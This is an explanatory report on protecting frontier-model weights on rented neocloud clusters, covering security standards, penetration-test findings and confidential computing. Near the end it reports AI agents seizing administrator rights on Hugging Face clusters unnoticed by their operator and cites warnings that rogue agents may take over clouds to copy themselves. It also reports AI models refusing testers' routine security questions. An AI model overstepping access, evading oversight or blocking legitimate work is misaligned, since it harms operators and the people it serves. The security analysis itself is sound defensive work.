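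The lab can't take over the last row under any arrangement. Even a tenant that rents a whole data centre doesn't own the building, and a neocloud that leases the site may need its landlord's permission to alter the building.

### Do SL4 and SL5 need government help?

RAND does not say that SL4 requires government help. The only direct official support in its SL4 measures is that counterintelligence agencies would, "if possible", help monitor people with direct access to the weights. A lab can hire people who have worked against foreign intelligence services, and it can follow FedRAMP High controls without obtaining the official certificate. The main obstacles are commercial and technical, because a provider has to offer the boutique service and someone has to audit hardware that chip makers don't normally open to customers. In 2024, RAND described GPUs and network cards as a particularly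 large gap.

Unlike the lower levels, SL5 requires some things that are hard to buy. RAND suggests that the national security community could provide a short list of trusted hardware suppliers and develop or recommend software. It also advises consulting government bodies for the full rules on protecting top-secret intelligence, but doesn't require those bodies to accredit the site.

Nevo goes further in his proposal for a national programme. He writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states, and that such a data centre is unlikely without US government support. He wants the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy to begin with small pilot sites that would run finished models but not do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Full-scale sites would follow at a cost of tens of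 billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

In that plan, a neocloud could help to build or run a site, but the lab would no longer rent from it. The sequence Nevo proposes also suggests that rented training is among the last things to reach SL5, since his pilots leave out pretraining. However, he is arguing for public money and does not test whether a private company could build such a site on its own.

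### The draft SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, which started in March 2025, is trying to find out how much the private sector can do. Thiergart co-wrote its draft standard with five others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports more than 50 participants, including chip providers, while the draft standard reports 100 people on the technical side alone.

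Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, and Jason Kichen, chief information security officer of the neocloud Fluidstack, for their contributions. They add that the people thanked do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and they make no claim about the security of Fluidstack's own sites.

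The draft is version 0.1, from March 2026. An apparently unofficial copy of its website, under the name of the SL5 Task Force (2026), shows a 4 June update with the same version number. There is no clear sign of a later version.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the original controls and adds to them. For instance, the catalogue requires an organisation to restrict who may enter a facility without an escort, but leaves the criteria to the organisation. The draft allows only people in the highest of its five trust tiers to enter unescorted, and even they may not be there alone. This format suits organisations that already follow the catalogue, because they can see what they would have to change.

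The overlay is deliberately incomplete, covering only measures that take years to prepare, such as building secure facilities and getting new security features into chips. A provider that satisfied every control in version 0.1 would therefore still fall short of SL5. The full standard is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the US government's cloud authorisation for data classified up to Secret, and later versions will explain how the two fit together.

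The task force chose this order because it wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can retrofit the slow parts on short notice. A lab can change its login rules in a week, but if its chips lack a security feature, it has to wait for a new generation of chips.

### The air-gapped network and the Weight Enclave

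The draft describes two main zones. In the outer one, the SL5 Network, a lab develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. The network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can still cover several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links, as long as every location meets the same rules. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

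The Weight Enclaves inside this network hold the systems with direct access to the weights. Training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings all take place there. An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't open interactive sessions. Experiments that AI models write and run take place in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network. Hardware limits on outbound data are meant to keep the weights inside even if other defences fail.

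Each enclave has to fit inside one physical facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Data too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to spread a training run over several sites, because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data. They speculate that some kinds of training could, for example, synchronise once a day by physically moving the data. They list the security of long-distance links as an open question, so this restriction may change.

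The draft also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The answer determines whether a neocloud can put an SL5 customer in part of an existing site or has to give that customer the whole site.

### What the draft would mean for a lab that rents

An air gap would change the neocloud's job more than the lab's. Neoclouds monitor and repair their machines partly through remote software, but a connection from the cluster to the provider's central systems would break the air gap. The provider would have to install a separate management plane inside the secure network and staff it on site. It could no longer bring in experts remotely for unusual failures.

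Repairs would also need more people. Under the draft, someone in the highest trust tier must escort a vendor's technician at all times. Meta's Llama 3 run had nearly eight unplanned interruptions a day. If a quarter of them required someone to go to a machine, a similar cluster would need about two escorted visits a day, and the larger clusters that labs now train on would need more. A provider could avoid most of the escorting by getting its own technicians into the highest tier, but then it would have to vet them as strictly as the lab vets the people in charge of its weights.

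Renting also separates the lab from its hardware suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues want organisations to negotiate security features with chip makers while a chip is being designed, and to test a sample before accepting delivery. They particularly want accelerators (AI chips such as GPUs) that can block access from their host server. The neocloud usually buys the chips, so the lab needs the neocloud to make these demands and let the lab's engineers take part in the tests.

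The same problem affects the list of suppliers that the draft requires. The list covers direct suppliers, which for a lab that rents could mean the neocloud and few others. The server maker, the site owner and the repair contractor would appear on the neocloud's list instead. To close this gap, the draft requires main contractors to pass security requirements on to their subcontractors, with checks that reach fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. A lab should therefore ask to see the neocloud's contracts with those companies, or at least the security clauses.

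Certification could also create a conflict of interest. The draft lets an organisation's chief security officer or a site security manager, rather than the government, approve a facility. On a rented site, the security manager may work for the provider and would then be approving a building that their employer earns money from. Thiergart and colleagues already question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A lab could reduce the conflict by insisting that its own chief security officer or an outside inspector make the decision.

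Timing may be the most practical issue, because sites still in planning are the easiest to adapt. About 2.9 gigawatts of the power CoreWeave had under contract at the end of September 2026 was not yet active. A lab that wants the option of SL5 on rented machines in 2028 probably has to put the building and hardware requirements into contracts it signs now, even if it never uses the option. Otherwise its provider has little reason to pay for them.

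The government remains a possible bottleneck. One of the main open questions for Thiergart and colleagues is whether private background checks can be good enough for SL5. They also mention encryption devices and trusted chip manufacturing that are available only to the government and its contractors. A neocloud with government contracts may get access to some of these before a lab can.

### Is a hosted run only as secure as its weakest party?

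The usual argument for this claim starts from RAND's point that strength in one area of security does not make up for weakness in another. On a rented cluster, different companies often handle those areas, so a sensible attacker targets the company with the weakest defences.

When the routes are independent, a run is less secure than its weakest party. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of stealing the weights through the lab, 30% through the neocloud and 10% through the site owner. If it tries all three, it succeeds at least once about 40% of the time, because 1 − (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.40. Perfect security at the lab would reduce this only to 37%.

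The calculation assumes that an attacker who breaks into the neocloud or the site gets readable weights. Suppose instead that the lab encrypts the weights so well that an attacker who has broken into either company has only a 20% chance of defeating the encryption. The overall chance of theft then falls to about 12%. The neocloud is no more secure than before, but its weaknesses matter much less because the attacker must also defeat the encryption.

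A lab can use RAND's idea of independent security layers to check which situation it is in. SL3 requires two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight, and each should hold even if all the others have failed completely. The lab can check which of its layers would survive if an attacker controlled the provider's entire management plane. A firewall run by the provider would not, and neither would a log stored on the provider's servers. If none survive, the lab has only one layer against an attack through its provider, even if it has counted more.

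The weakest-party claim mostly holds during ordinary training. The GPUs need unencrypted weights to compute with, so someone with enough control over the servers may be able to copy them. Encrypting stored checkpoints helps against a stolen drive or a dishonest storage administrator, but much less against someone who controls the training servers, because those servers need the key to load the checkpoint.

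Confidential computing could change this by keeping the weights unreadable to the machine's operator while they are in use. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step. But RAND says the hardware must resist physical attacks, the key must never leave the protected environment, and only audited, signed code may run there. RAND described this code as running a finished model and releasing only the answers. Training code is harder to restrict because it changes more often and has to save the weights. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still fell short of what SL5 needs, partly because Nvidia excludes physical attacks from its security promises.

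Even when encryption keeps the neocloud from reading the weights, the lab must instead trust the chip maker, whose hardware holds the keys and whose signatures determine which firmware runs. This may be a good trade, since a large chip maker has more to spend on security than most neoclouds, but many labs would then share the same weak point.

The claim can also make renting look worse than it is, because a lab with its own data centre still depends on guards, server makers and repair contractors. RAND points out that at SL1 organisations gain a good deal of protection simply by using modern cloud providers, and a young lab with a small security team may well be the weakest party. The disadvantage of renting becomes more serious at SL3 and above, where the lab needs detailed control over the provider's staff and buildings.

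Encryption is least effective against sabotage. RAND's security levels concern theft, but the draft SL5 Standard also aims to keep models intact and available. A provider that can't read the weights can still cut the power or delay repairs until a training run is months behind schedule.

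## How secure are neoclouds today?

Some neoclouds fell short of SL2 in the spring and summer of 2026. The best public evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, which tests GPU clouds for its ClusterMAX ratings. Between April and July, its testers examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. Nanos and colleagues report that the testers found several ways to see or reach other customers' systems. The results are weaker evidence about frontier training, because most of the flaws were in shared services that frontier labs tend to avoid.

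### How SemiAnalysis tested

The testers used the clusters as a customer would. They compared software versions with public security bulletins, checked settings and sometimes built a working demonstration of an attack. They looked only for already published flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years. They also interviewed providers and their customers about the systems' design.

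AI models helped the testers, but less than they wanted. Anthropic's Fable refused even simple security questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol eventually began to refuse too. The testers wrote most of the demonstration code by hand or with open-weight models. A criminal could use the same open-weight models, and could get the same starting position by renting a machine.

The sample is limited to 25 providers that agreed to give SemiAnalysis a cluster, about 8% of the 323 that *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) counts in the market. The article also doesn't name most providers and describes the flaws through examples, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

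### What the testers could reach

The table groups the flaws by type. Its last column is a judgement based on how each part works, because the testers did not compare hosting arrangements.

| Kind of flaw | What the testers found | Would dedicated bare metal prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control software | At one provider, they could run code in another customer's environment. | Yes, if the lab runs its own scheduler |
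| Weak separation on a shared server | At several providers, a test program escaped from its container (a lightweight package that isolates one application). | Yes, because the server has no other customers |
| Shared monitoring | At one provider, a single key opened every customer's logs and measurements. | Only if the lab runs its own monitoring |
| Missing or wrong network keys | They could see other customers' machines on the network between GPUs. | No, if other customers share that network |
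| Poorly separated storage | Some storage servers did not properly enforce who could use which volume. | No, if other customers share the storage |
| Open management network | Some customers could reach the network of the servers' management controllers. | No |
| Network cards that trust the server's user | At least one server gave its customer a path into the card that was supposed to confine that customer. | No, and bare metal makes it more dangerous |

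The most serious case involved a provider that used vCluster, open-source software that gives each customer what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. The provider's customers shared both servers and control software, which vCluster's documentation advises against. Some of the software was more than two years out of date. The network did not properly block traffic between customers, and anyone on the internet could reach a program that manages each server.

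Nanos and colleagues identified three possible ways to steal credentials and run code in another customer's environment. They built one in an afternoon and demonstrated it only between two of their own accounts. A company that sells access to AI models was a customer on the same infrastructure. An intruder could have read its users' prompts and perhaps changed the answers, including commands that some coding agents run without asking for approval.

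Another provider gave the testers a dashboard that showed their own four servers and, by mistake, another customer's. They then found that the key the dashboard used could read logs and measurements from every customer, including banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the test took place. The testers could see GPU usage, project names and the amount of data in each directory. Exposing this information is less serious than losing weights, but it would help a thief work out which servers were running a large training job and where its files were.

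The network between GPUs had similar problems. Large clusters often use InfiniBand, a fast network that relies on keys to keep customers apart. At one provider, the testers could see 532 machine names and connection points, including those of other customers. At another, they could see 80 machines even though their own four could not communicate with one another. That provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing its usual preparation. At least one of these cases seems to date from an earlier round of tests in November 2025.

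The second provider also confirmed that one of its own keys gave administrator access to every server in the cluster. For a frontier lab, this matters more than the visible machine names, because anyone who stole the key, or any employee who misused it, could have taken over the whole cluster without exploiting another flaw.

The network cards are a problem only when tenants have full control of their servers. Nvidia's BlueField cards are small computers with their own operating system, and providers use them to enforce the boundaries between customers. By default, the card trusts the server's administrator, who on bare metal is the customer the card is supposed to confine. Changes to the card survive when the provider reinstalls the server, so one tenant could leave malicious software for the next. The testers found this path open but did not demonstrate an attack.

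### How good and bad providers differed

Better providers had more than one barrier between customers. Where a provider put each container inside a virtual machine, the test program escaped the container but remained inside the virtual machine, which the testers did not try to escape. At the worst providers, a single outdated program or mistyped setting immediately exposed other customers.

Providers also differed in how quickly they installed updates. Microsoft's Azure, which SemiAnalysis rated Gold at the time, passed four version checks that an unnamed Bronze provider failed completely. But Azure's Nvidia driver was too old in both environments the testers examined, so hyperscalers have this problem too.

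Only a few of the neoclouds had an automated system for following security bulletins. The others largely installed updates on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. A monthly cycle is too slow to meet even RAND's 21-day deadline for SL2, unless the provider makes exceptions for serious flaws.

The overall ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of detail. In the full ClusterMAX 3.0 report, published in September 2026, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse reviewed 77 providers and gave medals to only 19. CoreWeave and Nebius received Platinum, Lambda received Silver and Crusoe dropped to Bronze. But security is one of ten criteria, alongside others like price and storage, and SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* describes the ratings as relative to other providers, so a lab can't translate a medal into a RAND level. CoreWeave advertised its Platinum rating mainly as proof of reliability.

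### How the providers responded

According to Nanos and colleagues, every provider fixed its flaws before the testers' 90-day deadline expired. The testers verified some fixes themselves and accepted written confirmation for others. The provider that had exposed the intelligence agency's data fixed the problem within a week, but the one with the vCluster flaws needed several reminders over a few months.

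Some providers answered slowly, did not answer or became confrontational. SemiAnalysis then told their current and prospective customers and investors about the flaws, and it says this worked every time. A researcher without SemiAnalysis's audience might have waited much longer. After the earlier round of tests, SemiAnalysis refused two requests from one provider's marketing team to remove or soften a sentence about the machines its testers had seen. The team said the sentence could damage the brand.

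Together is the only neocloud that Nanos and colleagues know of that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The others offer a contact address at best. Amazon and Oracle don't pay either, so the problem isn't limited to neoclouds, but it leaves less well-known providers with fewer people looking for their flaws.

### What the tests say about frontier training

The tests can show that a provider fails a low security level, but not that it meets one. An OC2 attacker could easily carry out an attack that takes an afternoon and relies on published flaws. The provider with the vCluster flaws therefore fell short of SL2 for customers on that shared service, and SL3 rules out shared machines anyway.

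The tests provide very little evidence about whether providers meet SL4 or SL5, because nobody bribed a technician, entered a building, tampered with a delivery or used a previously unknown flaw. A provider could pass every check and still be easy for a state to break into.

Frontier labs also usually rent bare metal, while the ClusterMAX ratings cover managed clusters. A lab with its own servers and scheduler avoids the worst flaw that the testers demonstrated, but it is still exposed to mistakes in the management network, the network cards or the provider's own keys. A provider that leaves software unpatched for two years on one product may not maintain its firmware much better on another.

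SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells research on neoclouds and frightening articles attract readers. There are still reasons to believe the article. Nanos and colleagues describe specific flaws and say the providers confirmed many of the fixes. They also report that they expected AI to cause a jump in the number of newly reported flaws in widely used software, but found no clear change in most of their data.

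At least one large customer has a similar impression. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said in November 2026 that some "top" neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms or physical datacenter security practices". Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds* reports that he had found only one neocloud with safeguards strong enough for him to consider using it for his customers' workloads. Wendell gave no test results but, unlike the SemiAnalysis testers, he also criticised physical security.

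### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

Neoclouds usually answer questions about security with two documents. One is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but availability, confidentiality, privacy and accurate processing are optional.

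ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company has to assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them and keep reviewing the results. An outside auditor checks that it does this.

Both documents are useful evidence that a company follows its own procedures, but the company decides which parts of its business the audit covers. A SOC 2 report can also exclude subcontractors' controls, which on a rented cluster could include the site owner's guards and locks. A logo on a website doesn't show which companies the report excludes or which tasks it leaves to the customer, so a lab should ask for the full report and check both.

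Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO 27001 certificate rates a company against a class of attacker, so a provider that holds both could be at SL1 or SL3. SemiAnalysis treats them as a minimum. Its 2025 ratings listed the lack of SOC 2 or ISO 27001 among the faults that could make a provider "Underperforming". Nanos and colleagues don't name the providers with the worst flaws, so we can't tell how many of them had passed these audits.

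*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examines how well such standards fit AI training. It covers SOC 2, ISO 27001, several US government standards and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Its main conclusion is that the standards work well for ordinary data centres, but their writers did not design them for training frontier models. It identifies six gaps:

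- **Internal traffic:** The standards concentrate on traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, where a firewall can inspect it. Training sends huge amounts of data between GPUs, over networks that have no equivalent inspection points.
- **Management plane:** An attacker who takes over the controllers or the software that manages firmware can spread across the whole cluster.
- **Hardware suppliers:** Few companies make the necessary chips and network equipment, so buyers have little power to demand better security.
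- **Checkpoints:** The standards do not say enough about who may read these copies of the model or how to detect tampering.
- **Detection and response:** Ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data, and shutting down a suspicious machine wastes expensive training time.
- **Physical security:** Outside classified sites, the standards rarely deal with the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, which a spy can sometimes use to recover data.

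Two of these gaps match what the SemiAnalysis testers found. The missing InfiniBand keys exposed internal traffic routes, and the open controller networks exposed part of the management plane. A careful auditor might have caught both, but a provider could probably pass an audit without anyone checking for either.

The foundation's analysis assumes a site with one tenant and one owner, which is simpler than most rented clusters. When a neocloud, a site owner and several contractors are involved, there are more boundaries between companies where a control can be missed by every audit. The analysis recommends starting from the US government's controls for high-impact systems and adding AI-specific requirements, as the draft SL5 Standard does. Until such additions are widely accepted, each lab has to write its own list of what a provider must prove.

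### What providers say about their own controls

CoreWeave, Lambda and Fluidstack all promise to keep customers apart, but they make different promises about their own staff.

In their 2025 review of CoreWeave, Nanos and colleagues called it the only neocloud with a "hyperscaler mentality". They report that customers approve privileged access by CoreWeave employees and that CoreWeave records each session down to the keystrokes. CoreWeave also blocks a server's operating system from reaching its management controller, checks firmware cryptographically before a server runs any jobs, and reinstalls servers between tenants. The company says it commissions penetration tests specifically for GPUs and InfiniBand. In the review, SemiAnalysis doesn't say which of these controls it checked and which it took from CoreWeave's description.

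Some CoreWeave customers complain about these restrictions. Common tools for running background programs and measuring performance are not available by default, so engineers have found awkward workarounds. A lab that wants SL3 will have to accept some inconvenience, and it should watch for workarounds that weaken the restrictions.

Lambda's documentation describes stricter limits on staff access. Its *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) describes single-customer clusters with no shared components behind the outer firewall. The customer can revoke Lambda's access at any time and then controls all access to the cluster. This is close to what a frontier lab would want, although revoking logins doesn't prevent a repair technician from physically accessing the hardware. Lambda's SOC 2 Type II report covers security and availability but not the optional confidentiality criteria.

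Fluidstack also isolates each customer's hardware, network and storage by default. But in *Security built for high-stakes AI*, it advertises that its own engineers maintain and monitor the cluster directly, with access controls and audit logs, and respond within 15 minutes. This helps uptime but gives more people access to the cluster. The company lists SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and a penetration test (a commissioned break-in attempt) dated October 2024. The test is about two years old, which is a long time in this industry, so a lab should ask for a newer one.

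Providers are adding security features. In June 2026, Nebius introduced customer-managed encryption keys and a way to make stored data unreadable by destroying its key. These are sensible improvements, but as with most of the controls above, the evidence for them is the company's own claims. A lab would learn more by having its own security team try to get from one tenant's servers to another's, or from the provider's office network to the lab's cluster.

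### From flaws to breaches

SemiAnalysis demonstrated attacks but did not show that criminals or spies had carried them out. Customers might not know if they had, because someone with the master monitoring key could have read their data without touching their servers. The only evidence might have been in the provider's logs. A provider with no known intrusions may therefore have missed one.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests how quickly an intruder could exploit such mistakes. Hugging Face is not a neocloud, but like many neoclouds it runs on Kubernetes. Nanos and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents got administrator rights on several of its clusters about 13 hours after they began running their own code there. The affected system had no rule rejecting programs that requested special access to the underlying server. Hugging Face contained the attack on 13 July, six days before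 OpenAI discovered what its agents had been doing.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned in September 2026 that rogue agents would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk*. Agents looking for computing power would not necessarily be looking for weights, but if they took over a cluster during a training run, they would also have the weights of the model being trained.

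## Can a lab keep its provider out of the machines it trains on?

A lab can keep its provider's staff out of the operating system, but it probably can't yet keep a determined provider away from the weights during a frontier training run. Confidential computing comes closest to doing this. It works on a single server with moderate overhead, but on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips it does not extend across a cluster's network at normal speed.

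### What the provider can still do on bare metal

Even on bare metal, the provider still has to restart frozen servers, update faulty firmware, replace broken parts and configure switches. Someone who misused these powers could reach the weights in several ways.

| Provider's power | How it could expose the weights | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Management controllers | Someone restarts a server with altered software, which reads the weights when the job reloads them. | The lab signs the startup software and approves each management session. |
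| Firmware updates | Someone installs a version that copies memory or turns off other protections. | The hardware accepts only signed versions, and the lab checks which one is running. |
| Physical access | Someone attaches a device that records data as it moves between chips. | The hardware encrypts memory and links, and someone supervises technicians. |
| Network cards and switches | Someone copies the weights as GPUs exchange them. | The GPUs encrypt their traffic, and the lab controls or checks the switches. |

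The management controller is especially powerful. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from the chip maker, reports that a technician can use it to operate the server as if sitting at its keyboard, change its firmware and cut its power. Restarting a server clears the weights from its memory, but the training job soon loads them again from a checkpoint.

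Network equipment matters because large training runs send the weights through network cards and switches that the provider may control. Each GPU often holds only part of the weights and fetches other parts from neighbouring GPUs when it needs them. To make this fast, the network cards read GPU memory directly, a technique called remote direct memory access (RDMA).

A lab can limit the first two powers by controlling how its servers start. Servers store certificates that determine which startup software they accept, and manufacturers often preload certificates from companies like Microsoft and Red Hat. The lab can replace these with its own, so that a server starts only software the lab has signed. But someone who controls the firmware may be able to restore the original certificates, so the lab also needs independent proof of what each server is running.

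The lab can also insist on brokered management access, where an engineer at the provider has to request a session, the lab approves it for a short time and a system records it. One of Nanos and colleagues' examples of bad design is a provider whose employees can get privileged access to a tenant's logs and dashboards without permission. CoreWeave advertises a service that forwards audit and access logs to the customer's own monitoring system, so an intruder can't delete the copies that have already left the provider. If the provider runs the broker, though, an intruder who controls the whole management plane may be able to bypass the broker.

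Frontier labs usually give neocloud operators read-only access, which stops them from changing the training software but not from copying any weights they can read. Read-only access protects the weights only if operators can see temperatures and error counts but not memory, checkpoints or debugging files. Firmware updates require write access, so the lab has to install them itself or grant a temporary exception.

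### Who should control the network card?

CoreWeave says it puts an Nvidia BlueField card in every server to keep tenants apart. Nvidia offers a zero-trust mode that blocks the path a bare-metal tenant could use to alter the card. Nanos and colleagues recommend restricting that path and reinstalling the card's software between tenants.

A lab should want this, but it mainly protects the provider and other tenants. The provider still controls the card and decides where it sends traffic. Nvidia goes further with its new Vera Rubin systems, the successors to Blackwell. It says their BlueField Astra security feature gives operators a single trusted control point that works independently of the server's own software. This makes sense for a shared cloud, but it makes the card an even more valuable target for an attacker who has broken into the provider.

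A lab that doesn't want to trust its provider needs either GPUs that encrypt data before the network card handles it or proof of what the card is running. CoreWeave has described a system that would check GPUs, network cards and processors from startup onwards, but said the system was still in development.

### How confidential computing works

The controls described so far mostly depend on the provider following its own rules. With confidential computing, the hardware enforces some of those rules instead, and the lab can check this before it hands over anything valuable.

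Nvidia's version needs a processor from Intel or AMD that can create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the rest of the server cannot read. The lab's software runs inside it. Labs on bare metal usually work without virtual machines, so they would have to add a layer that they had avoided. The process then has six main steps:

1. **Turning it on:** The operator switches each GPU to confidential mode and resets it.
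2. **Measured boot:** The GPU checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware. The processor and the GPU also record cryptographic fingerprints of the software they load.
3. **Secure session:** Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret key with the GPU. They use a method that keeps the key secret even if someone watches the whole exchange.
4. **Attestation:** The processor and the GPU produce signed reports of their identity, settings and fingerprints. The lab compares these with the versions it accepts and checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates.
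5. **Release of keys:** If everything matches, the lab sends the key that unlocks its checkpoint. If the provider has changed the firmware or turned confidential mode off, the lab keeps the key.
6. **Training:** The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the hardware and driver encrypt data on its way to and from the GPU. When the virtual machine shuts down, the system destroys the session keys.

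Data travels between the processor and the GPU through "bounce buffers", areas of ordinary memory that the provider can read. The buffers contain only encrypted data, so a copy is useless without the key. Each message carries a tag that reveals changes, and the processor and GPU count messages so that an attacker can't resend an old one.

Confidential mode also limits what the management controller can do. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU blocks every management path that could reach a tenant's data and reports only basic health information. It also disables a hardware debugging port that engineers could use to look inside the chip.

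The weights are less well protected inside the GPU than "encrypted" may suggest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted even in GPU memory, but Nvidia's white paper describes the GPU decrypting data before processing it, after which the hardware blocks outsiders from reading that memory. That barrier works against a dishonest administrator, but someone able to tamper with the chip itself might find readable weights.

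### How far the protection reaches

Nvidia has extended the protected area with each generation, but a frontier run needs thousands of GPUs working together. The table shows what Nvidia's system covers.

| Generation | Within one server | Between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast local connection | Across the cluster network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Yes | No: data between the eight GPUs travels unencrypted. | No |
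| Blackwell | Yes | Yes, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Not at normal speed |
| Vera Rubin | Yes, according to Nvidia | Yes, across a rack of 72 GPUs, according to Nvidia | Nvidia offers network encryption and is working on attestation for many machines. |

The last column matters most for training. Asad and Grunseid report that turning on confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPU memory and the network card. Data sent between GPUs on different machines has to go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other machine's CPU, and then to the second GPU. Each transfer between a CPU and a GPU uses the encrypted bounce buffers.

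This detour is slow. In one test, the path from processor to GPU carried 3.5 gigabytes per second with confidential computing and 51.6 without it. In another, the confidential path reached about 10 gigabytes per second. Adding processor threads did not help, because the system encrypts each GPU's data on roughly one processor core at a time. The tests did not cover training across several servers, but these figures suggest the slowdown would be severe for any run that constantly exchanges weights between servers.

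A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually remove the detour by letting a GPU and a network card join the protected area directly. The processor, the GPU, the network card and their software all have to support it. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that TDISP was not yet available on the system they tested.

Vera Rubin may help sooner. VentureBeat describes it as the first system to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, covering its 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. A rack has up to about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to run or fine-tune a very large model without sending the weights to another rack. Pretraining a frontier model would still take many racks.

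Nvidia says its ConnectX-9 network cards can encrypt traffic between GPUs in different racks at high speed. This would keep someone who taps a cable or copies traffic at a switch from reading it, but it may not stop someone who controls the card, so the lab would need attestation for the cards too. According to the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system is a challenge, and Nvidia has a solution for several machines. Most of this still rests on Nvidia's own claims, because Vera Rubin only began shipping in August 2026 (HotHardware, *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*).

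### How much it slows training

Asad and Grunseid measured training on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and two Intel Xeon processors. They ran each job with and without confidential computing, changing only the settings that turn it on. They tested a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them.

| Model | Time without protection | Time with protection | Slowdown |
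|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| The same model, mainly 8-bit numbers | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

An 11–13% slowdown would add 11 to 13 days to a 100-day run. If the lab paid $1 billion to rent the GPUs for those 100 days, the extra time would cost $110 million to $130 million. Some labs might well pay that to keep their provider from reading the weights.

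Almost all the delay came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs. The calculations ran about as fast as before, but NVLink lost 11–18% of its capacity for large transfers, and small transfers took about four times as long. A lab could reduce the delay by arranging its training so that the GPUs communicate less.

The 24% result is harder to interpret because 8-bit numbers, which labs use to speed up training, slowed it slightly in this test even without confidential computing. A better-tuned 8-bit run would spend less time calculating, so the encrypted traffic could take up an even larger share of the total time.

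The unprotected runs also used a virtual machine, so these figures leave out any slowdown from moving off bare metal. Confidential mode also disables the detailed timing tools that engineers use to speed up training, and the figures don't include the effect of losing them. Nvidia offers a development mode that turns the performance counters back on, but the lab has to make sure nobody leaves that mode on during a real run, which it can check in the attestation report.

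Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in low figures, though they also published the unflattering 24% result. They measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

Lower figures from elsewhere may not apply to training, which needs much more communication between GPUs than running a finished model does. Nvidia advertises "minimal performance overheads", but it ran its tests on a finished Qwen model. Asad and Grunseid also found slowdowns of only about 1–3% when running finished models on well-configured systems.

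### What happens when the attacker can touch the server?

Physical attacks are the main weakness. The draft SL5 Standard treats them as outside what chip makers promise to stop. In Nvidia's white paper, however, Nertney and Mandakolathur say the system should stop "basic" physical attacks, and they exclude only "sophisticated" ones. They specifically want to prevent leaks through interposers, small devices inserted between a chip and its memory or connectors.

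Researchers soon showed how hard this is. In autumn 2025, a team led by KU Leuven published Battering RAM, an attack on the memory protection of Intel and AMD processors. It used a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory, and worked on an older type of memory. Weeks later, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which worked on the newer type found in current AI servers and used equipment costing less than $1,000.

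TEE.fail is the more serious of the two for a lab. It recovered secret keys from the processors, including keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation. A lab could check every signature correctly and still send its checkpoint key to a machine that the attacker can read.

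The attack requires physical access and administrator-level control of the server. An ordinary hacker would struggle to get both, but a provider has them by default. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That position is partly reasonable, because a locked and supervised server room makes such an attack much harder, but the provider or site owner often controls that room on a rented cluster.

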